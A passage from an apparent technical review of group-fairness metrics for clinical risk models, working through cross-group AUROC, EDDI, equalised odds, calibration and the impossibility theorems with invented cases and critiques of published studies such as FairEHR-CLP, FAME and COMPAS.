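Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues see such gaps as a disadvantage for the group that the model ranks lower. In the Minnesota data, women would come after men for preventive care. But a gap also appears when the predictions are correct and one group has a higher risk. If everyone in group A has a true risk of 20%, everyone in group B has a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts these risks exactly, xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0. Men generally die younger than women, so some of the Minnesota gap would remain with perfect risk estimates. A calibration curve for each group is needed to tell whether the model underestimates the lower-ranked group's risk.

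The cross-group and within-group figures can also favour different groups. In about 20,000 patients from a US records database, the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease had a concordance of 0.825 among women and 0.745 among men. In pairs of one man and one woman, the equations ranked the two correctly 81.5% of the time when the man should have ranked higher and 75.5% of the time when the woman should have.

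### One ranking figure for each group

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues count 16 xCI values for four groups, and 72 possible differences between them. One of their suggestions is to report only the lowest value, but they warn that training a model to raise that value could mean missing large improvements elsewhere.

Members of the same team later proposed a single figure per group. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, define the group-level AUROC (gAUC) of group m as

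gAUC(m) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0, and Gᵢ = m or Gⱼ = m).

A group-level AUC uses every pair of one sick and one well patient in which at least one belongs to the group. The group-level concordance index (gCI) does the same for pairs of patients ordered by time of event. With five groups, each measure gives five figures instead of one for each of the 25 pairings of groups.

The researchers applied both to PREVENT's ten-year predictions of heart attack, stroke and related disease. Their test set had 166,088 patients, 2,934 of whom had such an event.

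| Group | Within-group concordance | gCI | Within-group AUROC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |

The model seemed to rank patients about equally well within the Black, White and Asian groups, but both group-level measures differed between Asian patients and the other two groups. Patients with private insurance had a within-group concordance of 0.787 and a gCI of 0.816. The gap between public and private insurance was 0.104 in within-group concordance and 0.186 in gCI.

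The two group-level measures give opposite results for some groups, however. PREVENT ranks Asian and Hispanic patients better than their comparison groups by gCI but worse by gAUC. For patients with public insurance, the gCI is below the within-group figure and the gAUC is well above it. Wang, Hong and colleagues describe the patterns as related but not identical, and don't explain the reversal. One possible cause is that follow-up differs between groups. The concordance index leaves out a pair if the patient without an event dropped out of the data before the other's event, but the AUROC still counts that patient. If some groups tend to have shorter records, the two measures compare different mixes of patients. These results are good evidence that within-group figures leave something out, but they don't establish which groups PREVENT serves worse.

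A group-level figure also pools both directions of comparison, so an analyst who finds a low gAUC still needs the cross-group values to tell which group the model puts at a disadvantage. In the example of eight patients, nine of the 12 pairs that involve group A are in the right order, and so are nine of the 12 that involve group B. Both groups therefore have a gAUC of 0.75, although every misplaced patient in group B is ranked too low.

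### Which overall figures can be rebuilt from the groups

A measure is collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its subgroup values, according to one definition in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a paper on measures of treatment effects. The error rate and several other measures have this property, though their weights differ.

| Measure | Overall value is a weighted average of group values? | Weight of each group |
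|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Brier score | Yes | Its share of all patients |
| TPR, FNR | Yes | Its share of patients with the outcome |
| FPR | Yes | Its share of patients without the outcome |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | Its share of flagged patients |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Yes | Its share of predicted events |
| ECE | No | |
| AUROC, concordance index | No | |

ECE fails because errors in opposite directions cancel when an analyst pools the groups, as in the earlier example of cardiovascular risk.

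AUROC fails because it also depends on comparisons between groups. The eight patients had an AUROC of 1.0 in each group, but across all 16 pairs of one sick and one well patient the model ranks 13 correctly, which is 0.81. No weighted average of 1.0 and 1.0 can give 0.81. The full calculation needs the cross-group values:

AUROC = Σ w(a, b) × xAUC(a, b), summed over every ordered pair of groups, including each group with itself.

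The weight w(a, b) is group a's share of the sick patients multiplied by group b's share of the well patients. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the concordance index.

The overall AUROC can also be higher than that of any group. Suppose group A has 100 sick and 100 well patients, group B has 10 sick and 190 well, and the model gives everyone in A the same high score and everyone in B the same low one. The scores don't separate sick from well patients within either group, so both group AUROCs are 0.5, but the overall AUROC is 0.78. The model ranks every sick patient in B below every well patient in A, but these make up only 3% of all sick–well pairs, so they barely lower the overall AUROC.

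Readers can use collapsible measures to check a paper's arithmetic or calculate a result it left out. If a model's error rate is 12% overall and 10% in a group that makes up 90% of patients, its error rate in the remaining patients must be 30%. An AUROC of 0.85 overall and 0.86 in that group would not determine the AUROC in the remaining patients.

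## When do the measures contradict one another?

Different measures can rank the same two groups in opposite orders because each uses a different set of patients as its denominator. The four invented cases below illustrate this, each with 8,000 patients in group A and 2,000 in group B.

### Case 1: equal detection, unequal alerts

Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease. In both groups the model flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the well ones.

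| | Sick, flagged | Sick, missed | Well, flagged | Well, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 | 160 | 720 | 6,480 |
| Group B | 320 | 80 | 160 | 1,440 |

The equalised-odds gap is zero because the true positive rates (TPRs) and false positive rates (FPRs) match. The model is wrong slightly more often in B (240 patients, 12%) than in A (880 patients, 11%), because it makes mistakes more often on sick patients and a larger share of B's patients are sick. The signed EDDI is 0.003 and the sign-agnostic EDDI is 0.005, both close to zero.

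The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 47% in A and 67% in B, so an alert is more often a false alarm in A. Among patients the model clears, 2.4% are ill in A and 5.3% in B, so a reassuring result is more often wrong in B. A hospital that checked only the equalised-odds gap would miss both differences.

### Case 2: equal error rates, unequal detection

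Group A is unchanged. In group B, the model now misses 200 of the 400 sick patients and wrongly flags 20 of the 1,600 well ones. That makes 220 errors, or 11%, the same rate as in A, so both versions of EDDI are zero.

The model is fairer by EDDI than in case 1, even though it misses 120 more sick patients in B. The index improves only because the model also raises 140 fewer false alarms. The TPR is 80% in A and 50% in B.

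The PPV reverses the comparison again. It is 91% in B, almost double the figure for A, so a clinician treating B's patients would find the alerts very reliable, even though half of the sick patients in B would never trigger one.

### Case 3: correct risks, unequal errors

In this case every patient has a true risk of either 5% or 60%, and the model predicts it exactly. The decision threshold is 50%, so the model flags only the patients at 60%. They make up 10% of group A and 40% of group B, which is 800 patients in each group.

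| | Patients at 60% risk (all flagged) | Of these, sick | Patients at 5% risk (none flagged) | Of these, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 480 | 7,200 | 360 |
| Group B | 800 | 480 | 1,200 | 60 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its PPV is 60% in each. But its TPR is 57% in A (480 of 840) and 89% in B (480 of 540), while its error rate is 8.5% in A and 19% in B. The model performs worse in A on missed disease, and worse in B on error rate and false alarms.

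### Case 4: the same decisions, wrong risks

The patients, their true risks and group A's scores are the same as in case 3. In group B, the model now gives 1% to patients whose true risk is 5%, and 90% to those whose true risk is 60%. The same patients are above and below the 50% threshold, so every measure that depends on that threshold stays the same. The AUROC within each group also doesn't change.

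The average predicted risk in B is now 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 90% = 36.6%, although only 27% of the group have the outcome. This error matters once somebody uses the score in another way. If an emergency department sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 2%, it would send home 1,200 patients from B, 60 of them sick, and keep all 7,200 patients from A who had the same true risk.

The table below gives the results for all four cases. Where a cell has two figures, A's comes first. The observed-to-expected ratio in the last row does not apply to the first two cases because they specify only which patients the model flagged.

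| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 11% / 12% | 11% / 11% | 8.5% / 19% | 8.5% / 19% |
| Signed EDDI | 0.003 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Sign-agnostic EDDI | 0.005 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TPR | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% | 57% / 89% | 57% / 89% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0 | 30 points | 32 points | 32 points |
| FPR | 10% / 10% | 10% / 1.3% | 4.5% / 21.9% | 4.5% / 21.9% |
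| PPV | 47% / 67% | 47% / 91% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | – | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.74 |

The equal-opportunity gap is about the same size in cases 2 and 3, but the model misses more disease in group B in case 2 and in group A in case 3. The gap in case 2 arises because the model either understates risk in B or applies a stricter standard there, while the gap in case 3 does not come from a fault in the model.

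### Why error rates and predictive values cannot all match

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Researchers proved this during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

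Both statements were true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Take a group of N patients with prevalence p. The model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

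(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, the right-hand side differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too. In case 1, for example, matching B's PPV to A's 47% while keeping the TPR at 80% would require raising B's FPR from 10% to 22.5%, which would increase false alarms among B's well patients from 160 to 360.

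In Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS scores for 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. The identity implies that, with equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, which is the ratio of the two groups' odds of reoffending. The actual imbalance was larger because COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants. The imbalance persisted when Chouldechova raised the cut-off for "high risk" from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale.

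The result has exceptions even when prevalence differs. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that all three rates can match if the model has no true positives or no false positives. Only the second kind of model could be valuable. Suppose it flags half of the sick patients in each group and no well ones. The TPR is 50%, the FPR is zero and the PPV is 100% in both groups, whatever their prevalence. However, the share of unflagged patients who are sick still differs between the groups. With the prevalences of case 1, it would be 5.3% in A and 11.1% in B.

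### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated.
- Sick patients have the same average score in both groups.
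- Well patients have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among patients who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among patients who do not. The two conditions on average scores are a version of equalised odds for scores. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

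The proof takes a few lines. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of patients in the group who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of well patients and y the average score of sick ones. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p,

or, rearranged,

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For each group, this equation describes a straight line on a graph of x against y, with a slope that depends on prevalence. Every line passes through the point x = 0, y = 1, where all well patients score 0 and all sick patients score 1. If the prevalences differ, the two lines cross only at that point, so x and y can both match across the groups only if prediction is perfect. If the prevalences are equal, the lines coincide and the groups can match at any point on them, including the one where every patient gets the same score.

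Case 3 satisfies calibration, so it must violate at least one of the other two conditions, and it violates both. The average score is 36% in A and 54% in B for sick patients, and 7.5% in A and 17% in B for well patients.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across subgroups or prediction is nearly perfect. This version is relevant to real models, which are never exactly calibrated or exactly balanced, but it does not by itself determine how large the gaps in a particular model must be.

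### How large the conflict has to be

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered that question for models whose scores are calibrated in the two groups combined. Their identity is

net calibration gap + net score gap = Brier score × (B's share of sick patients − B's share of well patients).

The net calibration gap is the average difference in outcome rates between B and A at the same score, with more weight on scores that are common in both groups. The net score gap is the difference between B and A in the average score of sick patients, plus the same difference for well patients, with similar weights.

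In case 3 the Brier score is 0.078. Group B makes up 39% of the sick patients and 17% of the well ones, so the right-hand side is 0.078 × (0.39 − 0.17), or about 0.017. Because the model is perfectly calibrated in each group, the whole amount has to appear as a score gap. About two thirds of it comes from well patients and one third from sick ones.

A developer can therefore shift the disparity but not remove it, unless the model becomes more accurate. If a new blood test lets the hospital in case 3 sort the same patients into true risks of 2% and 80%, the Brier score and the total on the right-hand side both fall by nearly half. The TPR rises to 83% in A and 95% in B, which cuts the equal-opportunity gap from 32 points to 12.

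Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase another and also made the models less accurate, which raised the total. Their paper also cites an empirical study of the impossibility results, which found that a model could often meet several criteria at once if users tolerated small violations, and that this was easier with better models.

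The identity is a limited guide to any one model. It adds positive and negative gaps, so large gaps can cancel and leave a small total, as they can in the signed EDDI. It also covers only two groups at a time.

It does not cover case 4 either, because there the combined scores are no longer calibrated. Smola and Smola derive a version that allows for this. Let e be the average score of A's well patients plus the amount by which the average score of A's sick patients falls short of 1, and let m be a group's prevalence minus its average score. If d₁ and d₀ are the differences in average score, B minus A, for sick and well patients, then

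(p_B − p_A) × e = (m_B − m_A) + p_B × d₁ + (1 − p_B) × d₀.

The left-hand side is 0.117 in cases 3 and 4 because A's scores and the prevalences are the same in both. In case 3 the m terms are zero, so the score gaps add up to 0.117. In case 4 the model overstates B's risk, so m_B is −0.096 and the score gaps have to add up to 0.213. The two groups' average scores for sick patients are 44 percentage points apart, up from 17 in case 3. Overstating the risk of the group with more disease made both calibration and balance worse.

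Understating the risk for group B, the sicker group, would narrow the score gaps, but the hospital would then tell those patients that they were safer than they are. Asking a developer to equalise error rates without also checking calibration risks this outcome.

When the measures conflict, ordinary training tends to favour calibration. Pfohl and colleagues expect a well-fitted clinical model to be calibrated in every group if its inputs carry enough information about group membership, and to violate equalised odds if the groups differ in risk. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that calibration by group requires the model to treat the groups differently, because it ties each group's average prediction to that group's own prevalence. This calibration also stops holding if prevalence changes after training.

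Adding more criteria does not remove the difficulty. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data of two groups differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. That violation may be harmless, because the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation. Still, passing a list of tests cannot certify that a model is fair.

### Why a correct model makes more errors in one group

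In case 3 the model predicts every risk correctly and applies one threshold to everybody, yet the error rate in B is more than twice as high. The reason is that the groups contain different mixtures of patients. Among patients at 60% risk, the model flags everyone and is wrong about 40% of them. Among patients at 5% risk, it flags nobody and is wrong about 5%. These figures are the same in both groups, and the group error rates are averages of them:

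- group A: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%
- group B: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%

The TPR differs for a related reason. The model cannot detect cases among low-risk patients. A has 360 such cases (5% of its 7,200 low-risk patients), while B has only 60.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Marginal patients are those whose risk is close to the decision threshold. If a doctor applied a stricter standard to one group, the difference would appear in the treatment of these patients. But an error rate also averages over patients whose risk is so far from the threshold that any reasonable standard would lead to the same decision. In case 3 nobody is near the threshold, so the whole gap comes from patients far from it.

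Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue on these grounds that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Their argument applies to every measure calculated from a table of correct and wrong predictions, including the equal-opportunity gap, the PPV and both versions of EDDI.

The PPV matches in case 3, but it can differ between groups even with perfect calibration and a single threshold. Suppose half of B's flagged patients had a true risk of 90%, and the model predicted this correctly. The PPV would then be 75% in B and 60% in A. If a hospital replaced the scores with the label "high risk", the label would mean a different average risk in each group.

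The problem is well known from research on policing. Outcome tests look for discrimination by comparing how often decisions turn out to be justified between groups, such as how often police searches find contraband. This rate is the PPV. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) applied an outcome test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and compared it with a method that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together. They found that the outcome test could give misleading results in practice as well as in theory.

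Corbett-Davies and Goel also object that closing the gap can hurt both groups. In case 3, the hospital could equalise the TPR by flagging about 5,330 of A's patients at 5% risk, of whom about 270 would be sick, or by leaving about 290 of B's patients at 60% risk unflagged, of whom about 170 would be sick. If 50% is the right threshold, either choice would go against many patients' interests. In the Broward County data, with an assumed best threshold of 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the FPR was to use thresholds of 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White ones.

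Their stated assumptions are that mistakes are equally harmful for all patients, the predicted risks are right, and there is no shortage of places. Even when these hold, a hospital might want to know which group gains more from the model. Net benefit, which subtracts weighted false alarms from true positives, is 0.02 per patient in group A and 0.08 in group B, so group B gains more despite its higher error rate.

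A gap in error rates can also shrink without any improvement in care. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of police arresting many more low-risk people from one community, which lowers that community's FPR. Similarly, if a screening drive added 4,000 patients at 5% risk to group B, B's FPR would fall from 21.9% to 6.1% and its error rate from 19% to 9.7%, although the model would classify every original patient as before.

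Differences in risk do not explain every gap. When a calibrated model uses one threshold, the group with more disease usually has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, as in case 3. In case 2, the group with more disease has a lower TPR and a lower FPR, which suggests a problem with the scores or the threshold.

In the Boston sepsis model, the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence all rise with age, as in case 3. But the published rates imply that about 24% of flagged patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with about 14% of those over 69. Flagged older patients therefore had a lower risk, which suggests that the common threshold was in effect stricter for the young. This evidence is not conclusive, because the PPV is an average that includes patients far from the threshold. A calibration curve for each age group near a score of 25 would give a firmer answer.

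### What a difference in risk may conceal

The infra-marginality argument assumes that each group's risk distribution is a fact about its patients. Critics reply that the distribution can result from injustice or poorer data.

If more of group B is at high risk because its members have lived for years with untreated high blood pressure, predictions that show this are correct, even though the difference in risk results from injustice in the patients' lives. In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel say that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately.

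Whether that defence is enough depends on what happens to flagged patients. If they get extra care, using correct scores gives it to 40% of B and 10% of A, and altering the scores would take help away from the group with the greater need. If doctors offer less treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of death, using the same correct scores turns earlier disadvantage into further disadvantage.

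*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023) compared false positive rates among intensive care patients by race, age, gender and social determinants of health, the living conditions that influence illness. The researchers suspected that the differences came from bias passing through the data into the model. The gaps alone cannot confirm this, because a correct model would also have unequal false positive rates if the groups' risks differed.

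The objection about poorer data is harder to answer, because it concerns the predictions as well as the patients' circumstances. A risk distribution depends on what the hospital knows. Suppose that in case 3 the test that separates patients at 5% from patients at 60% is missing from all of B's records. The best the model can do is give everyone in B the group's average risk of 27%. It is still perfectly calibrated and applies one threshold to everybody, but nobody in B reaches 50%, so it misses all 540 sick patients.

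In this example, the calibration gap is zero, but the equal-opportunity gap is 57 points. The FPR in B is also zero, lower than in A, so comparing false alarms would make B look better served. Of these three measures, only the equal-opportunity gap shows that the model misses a larger share of true cases in B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this weakness of calibration. They describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated even if it denies loans to most creditworthy minority applicants. They recommend using all the available information, which helps when a bank ignores data it already has but does less for patients whose data nobody collected.

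Such gaps in the data are likely in medicine. According to *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (2023), US patients receive care from several separate health systems, so one system's records are often incomplete, and models built on these records can be unfair to disadvantaged groups.

Biased outcome labels undermine all these comparisons. In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) apply this objection to COMPAS, where the finding of unequal false positive rates relied on records of reoffending that may reflect how heavily the police watched each group. The developer's defence of COMPAS relied on the same records, so the objection weakens it equally.

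Some researchers have looked for a middle position between treating every error gap as unfair and excusing every gap that differences in risk could explain. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a criterion with an adjustable parameter that sets how far a difference in prevalence can justify a difference in error rates. A policymaker chooses the parameter's value, which is still a moral choice but an explicit one.

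*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not usually perform equally well for all of them, and that researchers can often predict the differences from what causes the outcome in each group. It also investigates weighting patients to make the groups comparable before comparing results. In case 3, weighting B's patients to match A's mixture of risks would lower B's error rate from 19% to 8.5%, which would show that the difference in mixture explained the whole gap. This weighting is impossible when B's test results are missing, because every patient in B then has a score of 27% and no patient in A does.

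## What do the measures show on real clinical models?

On real hospital models, EDDI and the equalised-odds gap usually rank competing models in the same order. But their rankings differ often enough to change which model looks fairest, and a disparity can look much larger on one measure than on the other.

### Six models in nine comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested FairEHR-CLP on three outcomes (delirium, opioid use disorder and 30-day readmission) in surgical patients from three datasets: 46,933 patients from Stanford, 4,302 from MIMIC-III and 15,918 from MIMIC-IV. This gave nine comparisons.

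The study compared FairEHR-CLP with five other models. One left out demographic data. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each patient's demographic group from the main model's internal summary of the record, and trains the main model to make those predictions fail. The Fair Patient Model learns a compressed version of each record, using a loss weighted to represent patients more equitably. RoBERTa and ClinicalBERT are language models whose outputs go to an ordinary classifier, with no debiasing step.

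The preprint's results for MIMIC-IV are below. The equalised-odds gap (EO) is averaged over pairs of groups and then over five attributes, and is given in percentage points. EDDI is given in per cent. Lower values are fairer on both measures.

| Model | Delirium EO | Delirium EDDI | Opioid EO | Opioid EDDI | Readmission EO | Readmission EDDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demographic data | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
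| Adversarial debiasing | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Fair Patient Model | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| RoBERTa | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| ClinicalBERT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 6.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

For delirium, FairEHR-CLP has the worst equalised-odds gap of the six models but ties for the best EDDI, while the other five rank in the same order on both measures. A misprint is unlikely, because FairEHR-CLP's three equalised-odds gaps in the table average 3.5, as do the gaps that Wang and colleagues list separately for its five attributes in MIMIC-IV.

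The two measures could disagree because missed cases and false alarms offset each other. Half of the MIMIC-IV patients had delirium, so the two kinds of error count about equally in the error rate. If FairEHR-CLP missed more cases in some groups and raised more false alarms in others, its EDDI could stay low while its equalised-odds gap grew. Wang and colleagues did not publish the separate rates that would confirm this.

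For opioid use disorder, FairEHR-CLP has a much smaller equalised-odds gap than RoBERTa (1.5 against 4.2) but a higher EDDI (3.0 against 2.3). Across five training runs, the equalised-odds figures varied by less than a point, so the difference between them looks real. The EDDI figures varied by 0.6 and 0.9, so their difference could easily be noise.

FairEHR-CLP had a larger equalised-odds (EO) gap than both RoBERTa and ClinicalBERT for delirium in MIMIC-IV, and a higher EDDI than RoBERTa for opioid use disorder. These two results contradict the researchers' summary that it had "consistently lower EO and EDDI scores across all settings" than those two models.

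The nine comparisons contain 135 pairs of models. In 111 pairs, the model with the smaller equalised-odds gap also had the lower EDDI. The order was reversed in 19 pairs, and in the other five the models tied on one of the measures. One reversal is in the Stanford data, eight are in MIMIC-III and ten are in MIMIC-IV. Most of the reversals involve differences no larger than the variation between training runs.

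For FairEHR-CLP, the two measures also rank the five patient attributes by disparity in the same order within each of the three datasets. Race has the largest disparity at Stanford and in MIMIC-III, and age has the largest in MIMIC-IV. Gender has the smallest in all three.

The model without demographic data had the lowest score, or tied for it, on both measures in all nine comparisons, so choosing by either measure alone would favour it. But FairEHR-CLP predicted the outcomes better, by an average of 5.8% in AUROC.

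### The same disparity at two sizes

Two measures can agree on which model has less disparity but disagree on how much less. When Wang and colleagues trained FairEHR-CLP at Stanford to predict readmission from demographic data alone, its equalised-odds gap was 6.0 and its EDDI was 6.2. Adding vital signs and laboratory results reduced the equalised-odds gap by about four fifths, to 1.1, but reduced EDDI by only about one fifth, to 4.9.

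With clinical notes included as well, the equalised-odds gap was only 0.4 and EDDI was 4.4. Both figures can be right, because the error rate depends on how common the outcome is in each group. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their error rates is

difference in error rate = difference in prevalence × (FNR − FPR).

If the model missed half of the readmissions and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other patients, an EDDI of 4.4% would require subgroup readmission rates that typically differed from the overall rate by about nine percentage points. That is a large difference for an average over attributes that include gender.

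The equalised-odds figure is suspiciously low. Even if the model treated men and women identically and was tested on every Stanford patient, chance would usually produce a gap of about half a point between the sexes, and larger gaps between smaller groups. The model without demographic data has an even stranger result, with an average gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 over five runs. Because a gap can't be negative, the runs could vary that much only if four of them had almost no gap. The Stanford readmission figures are therefore weak evidence for either measure.

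### When almost every patient has the outcome

The two measures disagree more sharply in Hooman and colleagues' study of FAME, a model they trained with an EDDI penalty. They used data from 33,721 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III to compare FAME with four models of the same kinds, including a retrained FairEHR-CLP. The measures rank the five models identically for death in intensive care and for length of stay, but differently for mechanical ventilation.

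| Model (ventilation) | AUROC | EDDI (%) | Equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demographic data | 0.78 | 1.29 | 2.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.84 | 1.73 | 15.70 |
| Fair Patient Model | 0.83 | 7.51 | 13.50 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.84 | 9.67 | 16.40 |
| FAME | 0.84 | 2.77 | 0.55 |

FAME has by far the smallest equalised-odds gap but only the third-lowest EDDI, even though its training includes EDDI. The model without demographic data has the lowest EDDI. Adversarial debiasing has the second-lowest EDDI but the second-largest equalised-odds gap.

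The high prevalence of the outcome explains part of this. Hooman and colleagues counted 90% of the patients as ventilated, partly because their label included records of oxygen therapy. At that prevalence, the error rate is 0.9 × FNR + 0.1 × FPR, so a difference in FPR affects it only a ninth as much as an equal difference in FNR. A model with the same TPR in every group and a 30-point difference in FPR would have an equalised-odds gap of 15 points, but its error rates would differ by only 3 points. The model trained with adversarial debiasing may have had this kind of gap.

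FAME's two scores are harder to explain. An equalised-odds gap of 0.55 means that neither its TPR nor its FPR differed by more than about one percentage point between groups on average. Its error rates must therefore have differed because some groups needed ventilation more often than others. This would happen if FAME predicted ventilation for nearly everyone, since each group's error rate would then be its share of patients who were not ventilated. But the researchers gave the rarer class more weight in training, which should have prevented that. Each group's TPR and FPR would show whether it happened, but the tables give only the averages.

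FAME's worst disparity also depends on the measure used. Averaged over the three tasks, EDDI is highest for age (1.85, against 1.10 for insurance), while the equalised-odds gap is largest for insurance (2.48, against 1.57 for age).

### A perfect score for length of stay

For length of stay, FAME has an AUROC of 1.00, an EDDI of 0.02% and an equalised-odds gap of 0.06 points. It isn't believable that FAME could predict long intensive care stays almost without error from the first 24 hours of data, because long stays often result from complications that happen after the first day.

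The most likely cause is leakage, where the input data contain information about the outcome that would not have been available when the prediction was made. A model that used only the clinical notes had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for one that used only structured data, such as laboratory results. If some notes came from later in the stay, they could have revealed its length. Hooman and colleagues say they used only the first day's data, so leakage remains a suspicion.

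The preprint also defines the outcome in two ways, as a stay of at least seven days in its tables and more than three days in its task description. The outcome applied to 14.8% of patients, which seems low for a three-day threshold given that every patient had stayed at least 30 hours.

Leakage would also make the fairness results uninformative. A model that makes no mistakes has a gap of zero on every measure, so the agreement between EDDI and equalised odds on this task is not evidence that they measure the same thing.

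### How one method came second and last

In its original study, FairEHR-CLP had the second-lowest score on both measures for all three outcomes in MIMIC-III. When Hooman and colleagues retrained it on MIMIC-III, it scored worst on both measures for all three of their outcomes, with EDDIs of 8.84% for death, 3.85% for length of stay and 9.67% for ventilation.

The change of formula doesn't explain the drop. The sign-agnostic EDDI is never larger than the average of the absolute deviations, which is probably what Wang and colleagues reported, so the new formula should have lowered the scores. The two studies also had different patients and outcomes, and the first covered only surgical patients aged 50 or over. Researchers also tend to tune their own model more carefully than the models they compare it with. FairEHR-CLP's ranking in these studies depended far more on who ran the comparison than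 on the choice between EDDI and equalised odds.

### Four measures on one delirium model

In *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a delirium model on records of 59,047 surgical patients, 14.9% of whom had delirium. They compared racial and ethnic groups using demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and EDDI, and EDDI showed the largest disparity. Several members of the team also worked on FairEHR-CLP.

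The model's overall performance suggests why. Its accuracy was 84%, but it caught only 26% of delirium cases, and 45% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that its FPR was about 6% and that about 70% of its errors were missed cases. By the formula above, a group in which delirium was 10 percentage points more common would have an error rate about 7 points higher, even if the model had the same TPR and FPR in every group. That difference would count as a disparity under EDDI but not under equalised odds. The study's results don't show how much of the EDDI came from differences in how common delirium was.

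The low detection rate also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. A model that never predicted delirium would have been right for 85.1% of patients, slightly more often than the real one. The researchers' readmission model caught only 2% of readmissions. Because it flagged so few patients, its TPR could differ only slightly between large groups, and a small equal-opportunity gap would be weak evidence in its favour. Xu and colleagues present both models as demonstrations and did not tune them for use in hospitals.

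By race and ethnicity, the equalised-odds differences were:

| Group | Patients in the test set | Equalised-odds difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1,442 | 3.9 |
| Non-Hispanic other | 704 | 3.9 |
| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 81 | 2.8 |
| Native American | 33 | 2.3 |
| Black | 346 | 1.9 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,292 | 1.4 |
| White | 7,025 | 1.0 |

White patients made up 64% of the test set. If each figure is a group's distance from the overall rates, White patients would tend to have the smallest figure with any model, because they largely determine the overall rates.

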